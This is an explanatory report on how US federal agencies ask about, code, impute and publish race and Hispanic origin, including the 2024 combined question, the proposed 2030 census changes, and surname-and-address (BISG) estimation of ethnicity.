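The combined question is a worse record of race. In the 2015 test, roughly 70 percent of Hispanics marked only Hispanic and so gave no race, compared with 43.6 percent without a listed race on the 2020 form. When officials say the combined question gives better data, they mean fewer blanks, steadier answers and a closer match to how people see themselves. The data can improve in all these ways while the government learns less about which Hispanics are White, Black or Indigenous.

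### Do Afro-Latinos disappear?

Afro-Latino scholars and organisations led the opposition to the combined question. The Afro-Latino Coalition's *Changes to Directive No. 15* is a formal comment against it on behalf of more than 40 organisations and 200 scholars. The critics argue that Hispanic is not a race, and that Black Latinos face discrimination that White Latinos do not, sometimes from other Latinos. If the form lists Hispanic beside Black, the two look like alternatives, and a Black Puerto Rican may mark only Hispanic. Nobody can then compare that person's wages or rent with those of a White Puerto Rican. The UCLA Latino Policy and Politics Institute argues that confusion between race and ethnicity on forms has already led to undercounts of Black Latinos.

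Supporters answered with the bureau's data. *Census Bureau Research and Evidence Related to Federal Race and Ethnicity Data*, a briefing for Latino officials (Peña and Rios-Vargas, 2023), reports that 1.5 percent of Hispanics in the 2015 test gave Black as their only race when asked separate questions, compared with 1.3 percent on the combined question with write-in lines and 1.8 percent on the one with detailed checkboxes. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2023), a coalition of civil rights groups, said the combined question slightly raised the number of people identifying as both Hispanic and Black.

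Flores and colleagues then ran their own experiment. Between July 2023 and March 2024, the polling company YouGov surveyed 7,350 adults, including 2,400 Hispanics, and asked about race and ethnicity first. Half the participants, chosen at random, got the two questions from the 2020 census, and the rest got a combined question based on the government's 2023 proposal. The table shows how Hispanics in each group answered.

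| Share of Hispanics who also identified as | Two questions | Combined question |
|---|---|---|
| White | 62.4% | 28.9% |
| Some Other Race | 29.9% | 0.2% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Black | 5.0% | 3.4% |

Of the Hispanics who got the combined question, 66.5 percent marked only Hispanic, close to the bureau's result eight years earlier. If the fall in Black identification applied to all 62.1 million Hispanics in the 2020 census, about a million fewer people would be counted as Black.

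The table also matters for training or testing AI systems on people's answers about race. A model trained on answers to the two separate questions would predict that a Hispanic person probably identifies as White, while a model trained on answers to the combined question would predict that the person probably does not. Participants received one form or the other at random, so the difference comes from the form rather than the people. Pooling records from before and after a change of format would give the model a mixture that matches the answers to neither format.

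### Why the two tests disagree

The disagreement is smaller than it appears because the researchers counted different groups. The bureau's 1.5 percent covers Hispanics who are Black and no other race, while Flores and colleagues counted every Hispanic who marked Black, whatever else they marked. If a man would have marked White and Black on the old form but marks only Hispanic on the new one, the count by Flores and colleagues falls and the bureau's figure stays the same.

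The bureau's officials also pointed out that the total Black share did not change in any of their tests. This is weak evidence about Afro-Latinos, who are too small a part of the Black population to change that share much. In the YouGov survey, they made up 5.9 percent of everyone who identified as Black on the two-question form. If a third of them had not been counted as Black in the 2015 test, the Black share would have fallen from 8.3 percent to about 8.1 percent, a drop smaller than the test's margin of error.

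The new experiment has its own weakness, a small sample. With about 1,200 Hispanics in each group, 5.0 percent is some 60 people and 3.4 percent is about 40. That difference of 20 people could be due to chance, and it is statistically significant at the 90 percent confidence level but not at 95 percent. Flores and colleagues found a firmer result among people who had called themselves Hispanic in earlier YouGov surveys. Black identification in that group was 4.9 percent with two questions and 3.0 percent with one, a difference that is significant at the 95 percent level. But YouGov's earlier question allowed only one answer, so the group excluded Afro-Latinos who had picked Black, and they may be the people most likely to check the Black box.

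The fall in American Indian identification, from roughly 110 people to 40, is much harder to dismiss. Flores and colleagues had not expected it and knew of no earlier report of it. The bureau's 2015 figures also show a dip, from 4.2 to 3.6 percent. The drop was steepest among immigrants and among people whose origins were not Mexican, Puerto Rican or Cuban. The public argument has nonetheless been almost entirely about Afro-Latinos.

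The wording also differed. The bureau's published results from the 2015 test pool twelve versions of the combined question, none identical to the government's later proposal. One close version had a box for "Central or South American Indian," which the proposal lacked. That box alone could have kept some Indigenous Latinos from marking only Hispanic. Flores and colleagues could not check this because the bureau has not released individual answers from the test.

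There is also no fixed number of Afro-Latinos against which to judge either test. In 2014, when the Pew Research Center's question included examples such as Afro-Colombian, 24 percent of Hispanics said they were Afro-Latino or Afro-Caribbean. In 2021, Pew left out the examples, and the figure was 12 percent.

The evidence suggests that the combined question lowers the number of Hispanics who report a second identity. The drop is well established for White and American Indian identities and likely for Black identity, though its size there is uncertain. A large test of the final wording, with the answers open to outside researchers, could resolve the uncertainty.

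### Why people mark only Hispanic

People answering a list tend to take the first option that fits and stop, which may be part of the reason. If that were the whole explanation, each of the other boxes should lose a similar share of Hispanics. But among those who had earlier called themselves Hispanic, the White box lost 56 percent, the American Indian box 60 percent and the Black box only 38 percent. Flores and colleagues also suggest that some Latinos avoid stigmatized labels, which could help explain the American Indian figure but fits poorly with the Black box losing a smaller share than the White box.

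In interviews, federal researchers showed the combined question to Afro-Latinos who had marked both Hispanic and Black when they signed up, and about half now marked only Hispanic. These studies were small and meant to reveal how people reason, so that share is not a national estimate, but they do show that a person who holds both identities may report only one.

*Cognitive Interview Evaluation of a Combined Race and Ethnicity Question* (Willson and Schoua-Glusberg, 2024), a study of 150 people, describes a woman born in the Dominican Republic who identified as Afro-Latina and knew of German, Spanish, Italian and African ancestors. She marked only Hispanic because everyone around her saw her that way. "Black people don't consider me Black," she told the interviewer, and White people did not consider her White. In effect, she reported Hispanic as her "street race," which some critics of the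 combined question want the government to record.

Habit also affects the answers. Another woman in the study thought of herself as only Hispanic but marked both Hispanic and White, because she had grown used to adding White over years of filling in forms. Answers like hers suggest that some of the people who stop marking White under a combined question had marked it before only to comply with the form.

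*OMB Race and Ethnicity Cognitive Testing* (2024), which covers the other federal interviews, 100 in all, reports that most participants had no difficulty with the combined question and that Hispanic participants liked having their group in the main list.

### Is Hispanic now a race?

In 2023, Census officials Peña and Rios-Vargas responded to the claim that the combined question turns Hispanic into a race. They said that Hispanic was still defined as an ethnicity, that Hispanics could be of any race, and that anyone who marked Hispanic and Black would count as both. They also pointed out that the government makes little use of the separate race question. Widely used tables on voting rights and crime already put all Hispanics in one row, whatever race they report, so Black Dominicans were missing from the Black row long before anyone proposed merging the questions.

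This is a fair point about those tables, but it doesn't answer the critics. An agency can change its tables later only if it has collected both a person's race and whether they are Hispanic.

Some of the critics' objections to the testing are weaker. *Inadequacies with the Testing of OMB Proposal for a Single Question*, a fact sheet from the campaign Latino Is Not Race, states that the 2015 test left out the Northeast, where many Afro-Latinos live. But the bureau's slides list the Bronx, Brooklyn, Manhattan and Queens among the places it sampled more heavily, partly to study Afro-Latinos. The fact sheet also says the test was done only by mail, but people could answer online or by telephone. Its stronger points are that the combined question records a race for far fewer Latinos and that the results would be 15 years old by the 2030 census.

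Howard Hogan, a former chief demographer of the Census Bureau, thought the argument should have begun with the decisions that the data would inform, and that the government should work back from those to a question. "If you don't know what you need to measure, any question will do," he wrote in *Do Race and Color Still Matter?* (2022). Telles (2018), who later worked on the YouGov experiment, had concluded that neither format captures racial distinctions among Latinos well enough to monitor disparities. On that view, restoring the two questions would not give the critics what they need either, since so many Hispanics leave the race question blank or write in their nationality.

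The 2024 standard did not take a side on whether Hispanic is a race. Because people may see Hispanic as either a race or an ethnicity, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to treat all seven categories equally and call them "race and/or ethnicity" categories. Forms may no longer classify some categories as races and others as ethnicities, so the 2020 census form's note that Hispanic origins are not races would break the rule. The office also deleted the words "regardless of race" from the definition of Hispanic. Peña and Rios-Vargas's 2023 reply therefore held only in part a year later, because the government still had not called Hispanic a race, but agencies could no longer state on their forms that it isn't one.

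Agencies must also treat categories equally in published tables, applying the same rule to every category. This seems to rule out the familiar table that lists Hispanics of any race beside non-Hispanic Whites and non-Hispanic Blacks, unless an agency gets an exception.

### A sentence that backfired

The instructions in the government's 2023 proposal ended with "Note, you may report more than one group." The working group of federal officials who drafted the revision wanted to keep the note because they expected it to encourage people like the Black Dominican to mark both boxes. Testing done after their recommendation showed that the note sharply reduced the number of people who marked more than one group, so the Office of Management and Budget dropped it.

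Nobody has established why. Perhaps "you may" made a second answer seem like an exception, whereas "select all that apply" makes it part of the task. The bureau had tested the note in 2015 and liked the results, but the same test also changed the instruction from "one or more boxes" to "all boxes that apply." That change could have produced all of the improvement, even if the note itself made the results worse.

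The discovery also bears on the YouGov experiment. Flores and colleagues took their question from the 2023 proposal and describe its instructions as the same as those adopted in 2024, but the final version lacks the note. If their participants saw the note, some of the fall in Black and American Indian answers may be due to it rather than to the combined question. The specialists who wrote the note guessed wrong about its effect, so a designer who adds a helpful line to a sign-up form also has reason to test it.

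### Drawing a Middle Eastern or North African category

Under the earlier standards, people of Middle Eastern or North African origin counted as White. Community leaders had asked for a separate category since the 1990s, but in 1997 people could not agree on who belonged in it. For the 2015 test, the Census Bureau collected definitions of the region from 15 organisations, including universities, research centres and federal agencies, and kept the countries that appeared in more than half of them. This gave 19 nationalities, from Algerian to Yemeni, to which the bureau added 11 ethnic and regional terms, such as Kurdish, Assyrian and Arab.

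It then checked whether the people it had placed in the category would use it. Half of the test forms had a Middle Eastern or North African box. About 85 percent of people with these origins reported them under White when the form lacked the box, and nearly 80 percent used the box when it was there. Among Iranians, about 80 percent wrote their origin under White on forms without the box, and 85 percent put it under the new category on forms with it.

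The bureau also sampled groups that its definition left out but some people would include, among them Armenians, Somalis, Sudanese and Turks. Most people in these groups did not use the new box. About 70 percent of Armenians still reported under White, and 94 percent of Somalis under Black. Because of these results, the office left Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese out of the category's listed examples in 2024, although many public comments had asked for them. The Somali figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test form gave Somali as an example under Black and respondents were partly following its directions.

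In the YouGov experiment, 0.4 percent of adults reported a Middle Eastern or North African origin when they had to write it in, and 1.5 percent did so when they could check a box. People will not all use the box the same way, though. Willson and Schoua-Glusberg interviewed an Iranian woman whose friends had told her to "always choose White" on American forms, and they found that some people like her kept marking White along with the new category. A man from Istanbul, who thought of himself as European, marked Middle Eastern because Americans did not see him as White.

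Hispanic and Middle Eastern now have the same status in the federal standard, but they have different histories. Officials had kept Hispanic separate to avoid reducing the counts of other groups, whereas the Middle Eastern category was meant to move people out of the White category.

### A change on hold

The 2024 standard applied immediately to new federal data collections. For existing collections, agencies had 18 months to publish conversion plans and until March 28, 2029, to finish converting. In September 2025, when the plans were due, the Office of Management and Budget extended the timetable. It extended the timetable again in March 2026, while the revision was under official review. The Census Bureau has also withdrawn the combined question from the 2027 American Community Survey, the large yearly survey that provides detailed figures between censuses.

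The standard remains in effect for now, so one federal dataset may use the combined question while another still uses two. Researchers who compare them will need to know which format produced each answer. The combined question may never appear on a census form, because the Census Bureau's September 2026 proposal would remove race and ethnicity from the 2030 census.

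## How answers are coded, filled in and published

People choose their own labels when they fill in a census form. Before publishing the results, the Census Bureau uses several sets of rules to turn written answers into codes, fill in missing answers, and decide which rows of a table each person belongs in. It sometimes classifies people differently from how they classified themselves.

### From written answers to codes

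The Census Bureau (2024) defines coding as giving each answer a number. Written answers take more work to code than marked boxes because "Dominican," "dominicana" and "from Santo Domingo" all need the same number to be counted together. The bureau keeps a code list that places each detailed answer in a broad category. Coritz and Marks explain in *Census Bureau Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates* that this list shapes the tables from the census and the American Community Survey.

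Some commenters on the 2024 standard wanted the government to publish a complete list assigning every nationality to a category. The Office of Management and Budget declined, noting that nationality is only one part of a person's racial and ethnic identity. So the bureau has to decide for itself which origins belong to which race.

The two-question format leaves the Census Bureau without a good way to code Hispanic origins written in the race question. None of the five races in the 1997 standard includes Mexicans or Dominicans as such, so the bureau codes answers like "Mexican" or "Dominican" as Some Other Race. In 2010 it kept only the first 30 characters of a written answer and at most two codes from it. In 2020 it kept up to 200 characters and six codes, and many more of these answers appeared in the tables.

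### The jump in the multiracial count

The census counted 9 million people with two or more races in 2010, or 2.9 percent of the population, and 33.8 million in 2020, or 10.2 percent. Contreras (2026) reports these figures in *Race questions face new fight ahead of 2030 Census* and says the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to better question design, coding and processing, and the rest to demographic change.

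The number of Hispanics with two or more races rose from about 3 million in the 2010 tables to 20.3 million in the 2020 tables, which accounts for roughly 70 percent of the national increase in people with two or more races. Many of them had marked only White and written a Hispanic origin beneath it.

The sociologists Paul Starr and Christina Pao argue in *The Multiracial Complication* (2024) that the multiracial boom was largely a statistical illusion. If a person marked one race and wrote an origin that the bureau's software did not place within that race, the software added another race. Under such a rule, a man who marks Black and writes "German" because of one great-grandmother is counted as both Black and White. Starr and Pao object that the bureau confused ancestry with identity and treated national origin as race.

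Starr and Pao have the better argument about the label "multiracial." The bureau had invited people to write an origin, and its printed examples under the White box included German, Irish and Lebanese. A person who follows that instruction by writing "Mexican" hasn't claimed a second race. The bureau can reply that it only recorded what people wrote. The 2010 form had no line under White or Black, so people with mixed origins had less room to describe them, and some of the people counted as multiracial under the new rules would surely describe themselves that way.

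The bureau could have avoided the dispute by publishing the marked box and the written origin as separate facts. Someone who uses only the final category can't tell whether a person marked two races or marked one and wrote in a grandparent's country. An AI model trained to predict that category would learn the bureau's coding rule along with people's answers.

### How Brazilians became Hispanic for a year

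The bureau sometimes reverses an answer. The government does not count Brazilians as Hispanic, so when someone answers yes to the Hispanic question and writes "Brazilian," the bureau normally changes the yes to a no. It failed to do this when processing the 2020 American Community Survey. The Pew Research Center found that the survey showed about 416,000 Hispanic Brazilians in the United States, compared with 14,000 in 2019 and 16,000 in 2021.

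These 416,000 people were more than two-thirds of all Brazilians in the country. Because of the error, the data briefly showed their own answers, which the bureau's correction hides in other years. Many Brazilians have a sensible reason to say yes, since the question asks about "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish origin" and Brazil is in Latin America. Even the 2024 standard's definition includes people of "other Central or South American" origin, which a reader could easily take to include Brazilians.

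A statistical agency needs some rule of this kind, or the meaning of its category would vary with how each respondent read the question. But the rule means that a figure based on self-identification can contradict what most members of a group said about themselves. It also makes the data risky for anyone building a classifier. A model trained on the 2020 survey to predict Hispanic origin from country of birth would classify most Brazilians as Hispanic, while one trained on the 2021 survey would classify almost none of them that way.

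### Filling in the blanks

When someone skips a question, the bureau first looks for the answer in other information about that person, such as their other answers on the form or their answer to an earlier census. If it finds nothing, it uses the answers of other people in the household, who are usually relatives. If nobody in the household answered, it borrows an answer from a similar household nearby, a method statisticians call a hot deck.

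This is called imputation. Leaving the blanks out of the totals would mean assuming that people who skip the question resemble everyone who answers it. The bureau assumes that they resemble their families and neighbours, which is usually closer to the truth. A city's totals may be fairly accurate even though many of the individual guesses are wrong, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

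Even if imputation errors cancel out in the totals, an individual can still be assigned the wrong race. A dark-skinned Dominican woman who skips the race question and lives with lighter-skinned cousins who marked White may be counted as White. If Afro-Latinos often live among relatives or neighbours who report another race, imputation will tend to lower their count.

Imputation seems to have raised the overall share of Hispanics counted as Some Other Race. Among Hispanics who gave a race in 2020, about 39 percent were in Some Other Race alone, compared with 42.2 percent in the published tables, which include the answers the bureau filled in. One would expect this increase from a method that copies the answers of relatives and neighbours, who had often chosen Some Other Race themselves.

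A blank also does not show why the person left it. The Office of Management and Budget does not let agencies offer a "prefer not to respond" box, because it wants to maximise the quality and consistency of the data. Someone who objects to the race question therefore leaves the same blank as someone who overlooked it, and the Census Bureau assigns a race to both.

### One pupil in four tables

Even a complete and correctly coded answer can lose information when an agency publishes it. Take an Afro-Dominican girl at a school of 1,000 pupils, whose parents report her as both Hispanic and Black. Suppose the school wants to know whether it suspends some groups more often than others, and its records contain these (invented) numbers:

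| Pupils' answers | Pupils | Suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic and Black | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Hispanic only | 250 | 10 (4%) |
| Black only | 150 | 30 (20%) |
| White and Asian | 50 | 2 (4%) |
| White only | 500 | 20 (4%) |

The school suspends Black pupils, Hispanic or not, five times as often as other pupils. Four common ways of publishing these records would show the girl's group as follows.

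| Published table | Where she appears | Suspension rate for that row |
|---|---|---|
| Full cross of race and Hispanic origin | Hispanic and Black | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| School report, "Hispanic of any race" | Hispanic | 20 of 300 (6.7%) |
| Alone or in combination | Hispanic, and again under Black | 20 of 300 (6.7%) and 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Multiracial total | Multiracial and/or Multiethnic | 12 of 100 (12%) |

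The full cross has a cell for her, and a reader can see the problem at once. The two-question format makes this table possible, but her place in it still depends on coding. If her parents also wrote "Dominican" under the Black box on the 2020 census form, the bureau would code her as Black and Some Other Race under its rule for written origins, and she would move from the "Black alone" cell to the one for two or more races.

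The school report in the example puts her only under Hispanic. *Status and Trends in the Education of Racial and Ethnic Groups 2018*, from the federal National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), likewise leaves Hispanic people out of its White, Black, Asian and other race categories unless otherwise noted. Employers follow the same practice when they report their workforces to the federal government. According to the Office of Management and Budget, most civil rights reporting lets a Hispanic answer override any race, although SPD 15 does not call for this. In the example, a 20 percent suspension rate is averaged into a row with a rate of 6.7 percent, so the report doesn't show it.

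The alone-or-in-combination method counts her in both rows. The Office of Management and Budget recommends it for finding everyone who might have a particular experience, such as discrimination, and here it gives the right rate for Black pupils. But it doesn't show how the groups overlap. The rows for Hispanic (300), Black (200), White (550) and Asian (50) add up to 1,100 for 1,000 pupils, so some pupils must be in more than one row. Given only those totals, anywhere from zero to 100 pupils could be both Hispanic and Black.

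The multiracial total is the least useful to her. It counts her with pupils who are White and Asian, producing a 12 percent rate that describes neither group, and removes her from both the Hispanic and Black rows. The Office of Management and Budget warns that this method could move more than half of all American Indians and Pacific Islanders out of their own categories. Agencies may use it but should also publish another kind of table.

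The 2024 standard has a better option, listing the most common combinations separately. One of its sample rows is "Hispanic or Latino and Black or African American," which would restore the 10 of 50. Advocates, including the League of Women Voters, ask the bureau in a comment letter to go further and publish figures for combinations such as Black and Dominican wherever it can do so without exposing individuals. They also complain that the bureau is long overdue in answering comments on the new code list it proposed in 2024.

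Published data can therefore omit how race and Hispanic origin combine, whichever question format was used. Many datasets for training or auditing AI systems omit this too, because they have a single race column in which "Hispanic" is one of the values. An auditor with only that column can't find out how a system treats Black Hispanics, even if the people in the dataset originally answered separate questions about race and origin.

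### Four sources for a person's race or ethnicity

Agencies must use self-report wherever possible, but SPD 15 also allows proxy reporting (by someone who knows the person), record matching and observer identification. Observers do not have to choose a detailed group, and the Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to ask them only for the broad categories, because few people can tell a Guatemalan from a Salvadoran by sight. Most public comments on the subject leaned towards banning answers from anyone other than the person being described, but a few defended observation for some purposes, such as studying discrimination.

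For statistical surveys, agencies must tell data users how they collected, coded and edited the answers and how they filled in missing ones. The working group that drafted the revision had proposed only encouraging agencies to do this. The Office of Management and Budget made it compulsory so that users could judge whether the data suited their purpose.

The duty is weaker for administrative, grant and compliance data, which include reports from schools and employers. For these data, agencies should disclose their methods "whenever feasible." Disclosure might matter most here, because a school secretary or a manager is more likely than a census respondent to fill in someone else's race by looking at them. The standard also does not require agencies to mark imputed answers in each person's record, so a user may learn that an agency imputed some answers without learning which ones.

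None of the four sources is an estimate from a surname, a photograph or a writing style. The standard uses statistical estimation only to fill in missing answers in a collection where most people have answered, whereas an AI system that infers everyone's ethnicity uses it for every person.

### The proposal to stop asking in 2030

In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed a draft regulation, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans*, with two parts that it presents as independent. One would change who counts towards each state's seats in Congress, mainly by excluding noncitizens without green cards. The other would end self-reporting of race, ethnicity and sexual orientation in the census by banning questions about them from the 2030 form and any other questionnaire the bureau uses to count the population.

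The bureau's central argument is constitutional. It reasons that the census exists to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states, which requires only a count of people. It says the process "should be colorblind" and free of distortion by questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race." The bureau also argues that asking for such details puts privacy at risk and that a shorter form would persuade more people to respond (Schneider, 2026, *Millions wouldn’t be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn’t be gathered*).

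Apportionment needs only a count of people, but the census has asked about race in some form since 1790, and governments now use the answers for many other purposes, including drawing voting districts and enforcing the Voting Rights Act. The other two arguments are factual claims with little evidence behind them so far. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that the bureau's field test for 2030, which ended on August 31, used the race and ethnicity questions from 2020, so it could not show whether removing them raises response. On privacy, Schneider points out that the same administration had that summer banned the protections adopted for the 2020 data, in favour of an older method.

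Some supporters have a more ambitious aim. Russ Vought, who now directs the Office of Management and Budget, founded the Center for Renewing America, a think tank that published an attack on SPD 15 in May 2026. The think tank called the standard an "apparatus for classifying citizens by race," as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*. It argues that without official categories, nobody could set racial targets or defend racially drawn districts in court.

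The categories do make such policies possible. They also make it possible to show that a landlord or a school treats one group worse than another, and a government that stops collecting the data gives up both. Whether people see that as a gain depends on whether they think racial targets or undetected discrimination does more harm, a question that can't be settled with the statistics.

### Government records in place of answers

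Contreras reports that under the proposal, the bureau could still ask about race in the American Community Survey and other surveys, and could obtain demographic data from government records. When it works with administrative data, the bureau already combines records from several sources to determine people's race and ethnicity. But it has not explained how it would produce detailed counts by race without asking people their race, or whether this method would replace people's own answers in 2030.

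If it did, the government would still be sorting people by race, but without asking them, which is hard to reconcile with the bureau's appeal to a colorblind census. Civil rights advocates object that the change would give officials more power to decide what people are. SPD 15 does not require any agency to collect data on race, so a census without such data would comply with it. Publishing races taken from records would be harder to justify given the preference for self-report, since the bureau is able to ask.

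Records would also be a poor source for Hispanic origin. Some hold answers to separate questions on race and Hispanic origin, others hold an answer to one combined question, and some may come from an observer or a relative. Old records also don't reflect that some people would now answer differently. People whose race appears in no record would need imputation, which works when most of their neighbours have answered, but in 2030 none would have.

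The American Community Survey could fill only part of the gap. It samples too few households to give reliable counts for single city blocks, which mapmakers use to build voting districts. Its estimates also rely on population totals that start from the census. CTData's *Action Needed*, a notice from a Connecticut data organisation, warns that the census supplies the denominator for other surveys. Insights Association's *Dropping Race and Ethnicity Questions from 2030 Census* (2026) describes the trade group's letter to the commerce secretary, which predicted that losing the data would "hobble" the commercial research industry.

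Latino organisations see the two halves of the regulation as a combined threat. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation that relies on census data in voting rights lawsuits, told the bureau that the plan would worsen the undercount of Latinos and make them less visible. It opposes both the use of tax and other government records to check or fill in data and a possible new question about legal status. Experiments have found that a citizenship question leads households to report fewer Hispanic members. If the bureau asked about legal status but not about Hispanic origin, the census could miss more Hispanics, and the undercount would be harder to measure.

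### The comments and what happens next

The bureau extended the comment deadline from October to November 2. Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the proposal, counted 149,928 comments. Most opposed the rule, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). The opponents included 153 House Democrats, while 45 House Republicans wrote in support. A bipartisan group of 26 senators, 26 state attorneys general and the main associations of cities and counties also filed comments.

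The comment totals are a poor measure of public opinion, and the comments are more useful for the problems they describe. According to CTData, more than 75 percent of the comments favoured the change on September 18, and the organisation urged its readers to write in and reverse that. An outside analysis of 52,424 comments published by October 16, which Contreras cites, found that 86 percent were opposed. Public opinion had probably not changed in those four weeks, but opponents had organised.

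As of early December 2026, the regulation is still a proposal. The bureau must send Congress the list of topics for the 2030 census by April 1, 2027, and the exact questions by April 1, 2028. Congress has final authority over the census, and Michigan Public expects legal challenges. *Proposed Rule on the 2030 Census* (2026), a guide from the National Association of Counties (NACo), notes that writing residence criteria into the Code of Federal Regulations would make them harder to change than the notices the bureau has used until now. The ban on race and ethnicity questions would go into the same code. A president who takes office in January 2029 could still try to undo it, with a little over a year left before the count.

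## Estimating Hispanic origin from surnames and addresses

If the 2030 census does not ask about Hispanic origin, anyone who needs figures on it will have to rely more on estimates. Health plans and lenders often don't know their customers' ethnicity, so for years they have estimated it, usually by combining names and addresses. The part of the method that uses names developed from lists of Spanish surnames that the Census Bureau compiled for its own counts.

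### Spanish surname lists

The Census Bureau issued a list of Spanish surnames with each census from 1950 to 1990. It used the early lists to count the Hispanic population of five southwestern states. In a 1976 survey, 15 percent of people in those states with a surname on the 1970 list said they were not Hispanic, and 22 percent of Hispanics there had a surname that wasn't on it.

*Building a Spanish Surname List for the 1990's* (Word and Perkins 1996) describes how the Census Bureau made its 1980 list of Spanish surnames. The bureau's computer records held no names, so researchers could not check how people named Garcia had answered the Hispanic question. Instead, they took the 1.4 million different surnames on 1977 federal tax returns and looked for those spread across the country in the same way as the Hispanic population. A name common in south Texas and rare in Minnesota was probably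 Spanish. The final list had 12,497 names.

Word and Perkins had better data for the next list. The bureau had attached names to about 7 million records from the 1990 census to measure how many people the census had missed. Word and Perkins could use these records to count how many people with each surname had said they were Hispanic.

| Surname | Hispanic share of householders | Hispanic share of everyone with the name |
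|---|---|---|
| Garcia | 94.5% | 91.0% |
| Santos | 60.3% | 61.5% |
| Silva | 57.3% | 60.0% |
| Martin | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Smith | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The householder column leaves out every woman who had ever married, because many had taken a husband's name. Including them makes Garcia a slightly weaker sign of Hispanic origin and Smith a slightly weaker sign of non-Hispanic origin.

Few surnames are as ambiguous as Silva and Santos, which are also Portuguese. Of the 8,614 surnames that appeared at least 25 times among householders, 666 belonged to Hispanics more than 75 percent of the time, 7,603 did so less than 5 percent of the time, and only 345 fell in between. Surnames are also more concentrated among Hispanics than among Whites. In 2020 the ten most common surnames among Hispanics covered 14.2 percent of them, compared with 4.4 percent for the ten most common among Whites, according to the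 U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026).

A list can still produce what Word and Perkins call errors of commission, where someone with a listed surname is not Hispanic, and errors of omission, where a Hispanic person's surname isn't listed. Adding Silva to the list reduces errors of omission but increases errors of commission, so whether it belongs there depends on what the list is for. Word and Perkins thought the publisher of a new Spanish-language magazine should include such names and a researcher studying death rates should be stricter.

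Any list of Spanish surnames will miss at least about 10 percent of Hispanics. Fewer than 1 percent of people with non-Spanish surnames were Hispanic in 1990, but non-Hispanics outnumbered Hispanics ten to one, so that small share came to nearly a tenth of all Hispanics.

When the Census Bureau checked its 1980 list against the answers of 5.6 million people in the 1990 census, the errors varied enormously:

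| | Had a listed surname but was not Hispanic | Was Hispanic but had no listed surname |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% | 21% |
| Texas | 4% | 12% |
| Hawaii | 61% | 60% |
| Married men | 7% | 15% |
| Married women | 18% | 27% |
| People who reported their race as White | 14% | 23% |
| People who reported their race as Black | 49% | 66% |

The middle column shows percentages of people with listed surnames, and the right column shows percentages of Hispanics. The surname list worked poorly in Hawaii partly because many Filipinos and Native Hawaiians have Spanish surnames.

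The list missed two-thirds of the people who reported being both Black and Hispanic. Some of them may have been non-Hispanic Black people who marked the wrong box. Word and Perkins report that about 7 percent of those who said they were Hispanic in the 1990 census said they were not when the bureau interviewed them again. Non-Hispanic Black respondents far outnumber Black Hispanic ones, so if fewer than 1 percent of them wrongly said they were Hispanic, that would be enough to explain why the list missed a larger share of Black Hispanics than of White Hispanics. We therefore can't tell from the table how many Afro-Latinos the list missed.

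### Adding the address

An address helps most with ambiguous names. A man named Silva in Laredo, Texas, is probably Hispanic, while one in a Portuguese neighbourhood in Massachusetts is probably not. According to the CFPB (2014), the federal regulator of consumer finance, researchers had traditionally used either surnames or addresses. The Federal Reserve, for example, used the Spanish surname list to identify Hispanic borrowers when it examined car loans for discrimination.

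Elliott, Morrison and colleagues (2009), in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity*, combined surnames and addresses in a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). They did this for health plans that wanted to reduce disparities among their members but did not know members' race. They tested the method on 1,921,133 members of a national health plan, and the estimates correlated highly with what members had reported about themselves.

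The method starts from Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability. To find the chance that a person named Garcia in a certain neighbourhood is Hispanic, one multiplies the share of Hispanics there who have that name by the Hispanic share of the neighbourhood's population. One then does the same for every other group and divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the probabilities add up to 100 percent.

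The second figure is in the census tables, but the first is not, because the bureau doesn't publish surnames by group for each neighbourhood. BISG gets around this with an assumption. It treats surname and place as independent within a group, so that Hispanics in Miami are as likely to be named Garcia as Hispanics in El Paso. The national figure can then replace the local one:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(surname | group) × P(group | place)

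The vertical bar means "given," and ∝ means "is proportional to." The left side is the probability that someone with this surname in this place belongs to a group.

BISG gets its surname data from a Census Bureau table. The latest edition, released in April 2026, covers 156,621 surnames that at least 100 people had in 2020, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026). For rarer surnames, BISG can use only the address.

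Both halves of the formula therefore depend on millions of people's answers to the census questions. If the 2030 census asks about neither race nor Hispanic origin, users of BISG will have to keep using the 2020 surname table and find another source for the make-up of each neighbourhood.

### A Garcia in Washington, D.C.

The 2010 surname table listed 1,166,120 people named Garcia, of whom 92.03 percent were Hispanic. That is about 1.07 million of the country's 50.5 million Hispanics, or 2,126 in every 100,000. The first column of figures below gives the same rate for each group. The second gives Washington State's 2020 population by group, from HSTA's table of state populations by race and ethnicity, *2020 Census* (2022). Until the 2020 surname table came out, anyone who wanted to use current population figures for a place had to combine them with older surname data.

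| Group | People named Garcia per 100,000 in the group | Group's share of Washington | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 2,126.1 | 11.3% | 240.2 | 90.2% |
| White | 31.9 | 38% | 12.1 | 4.5% |
| Black | 13.9 | 40.9% | 5.7 | 2.1% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 110.0 | 4.8% | 5.3 | 2.0% |
| Two or more races, or another race | 50.8 | 4.8% | 2.4 | 0.9% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 243.9 | 0.2% | 0.5 | 0.2% |

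One in nine Washington residents is Hispanic, but a resident named Garcia has an estimated 90 percent chance of being Hispanic, because a Hispanic person is about 67 times as likely as a White person to have that name. In practice, users would enter figures for a census block or tract instead of a whole city, but the arithmetic is the same.

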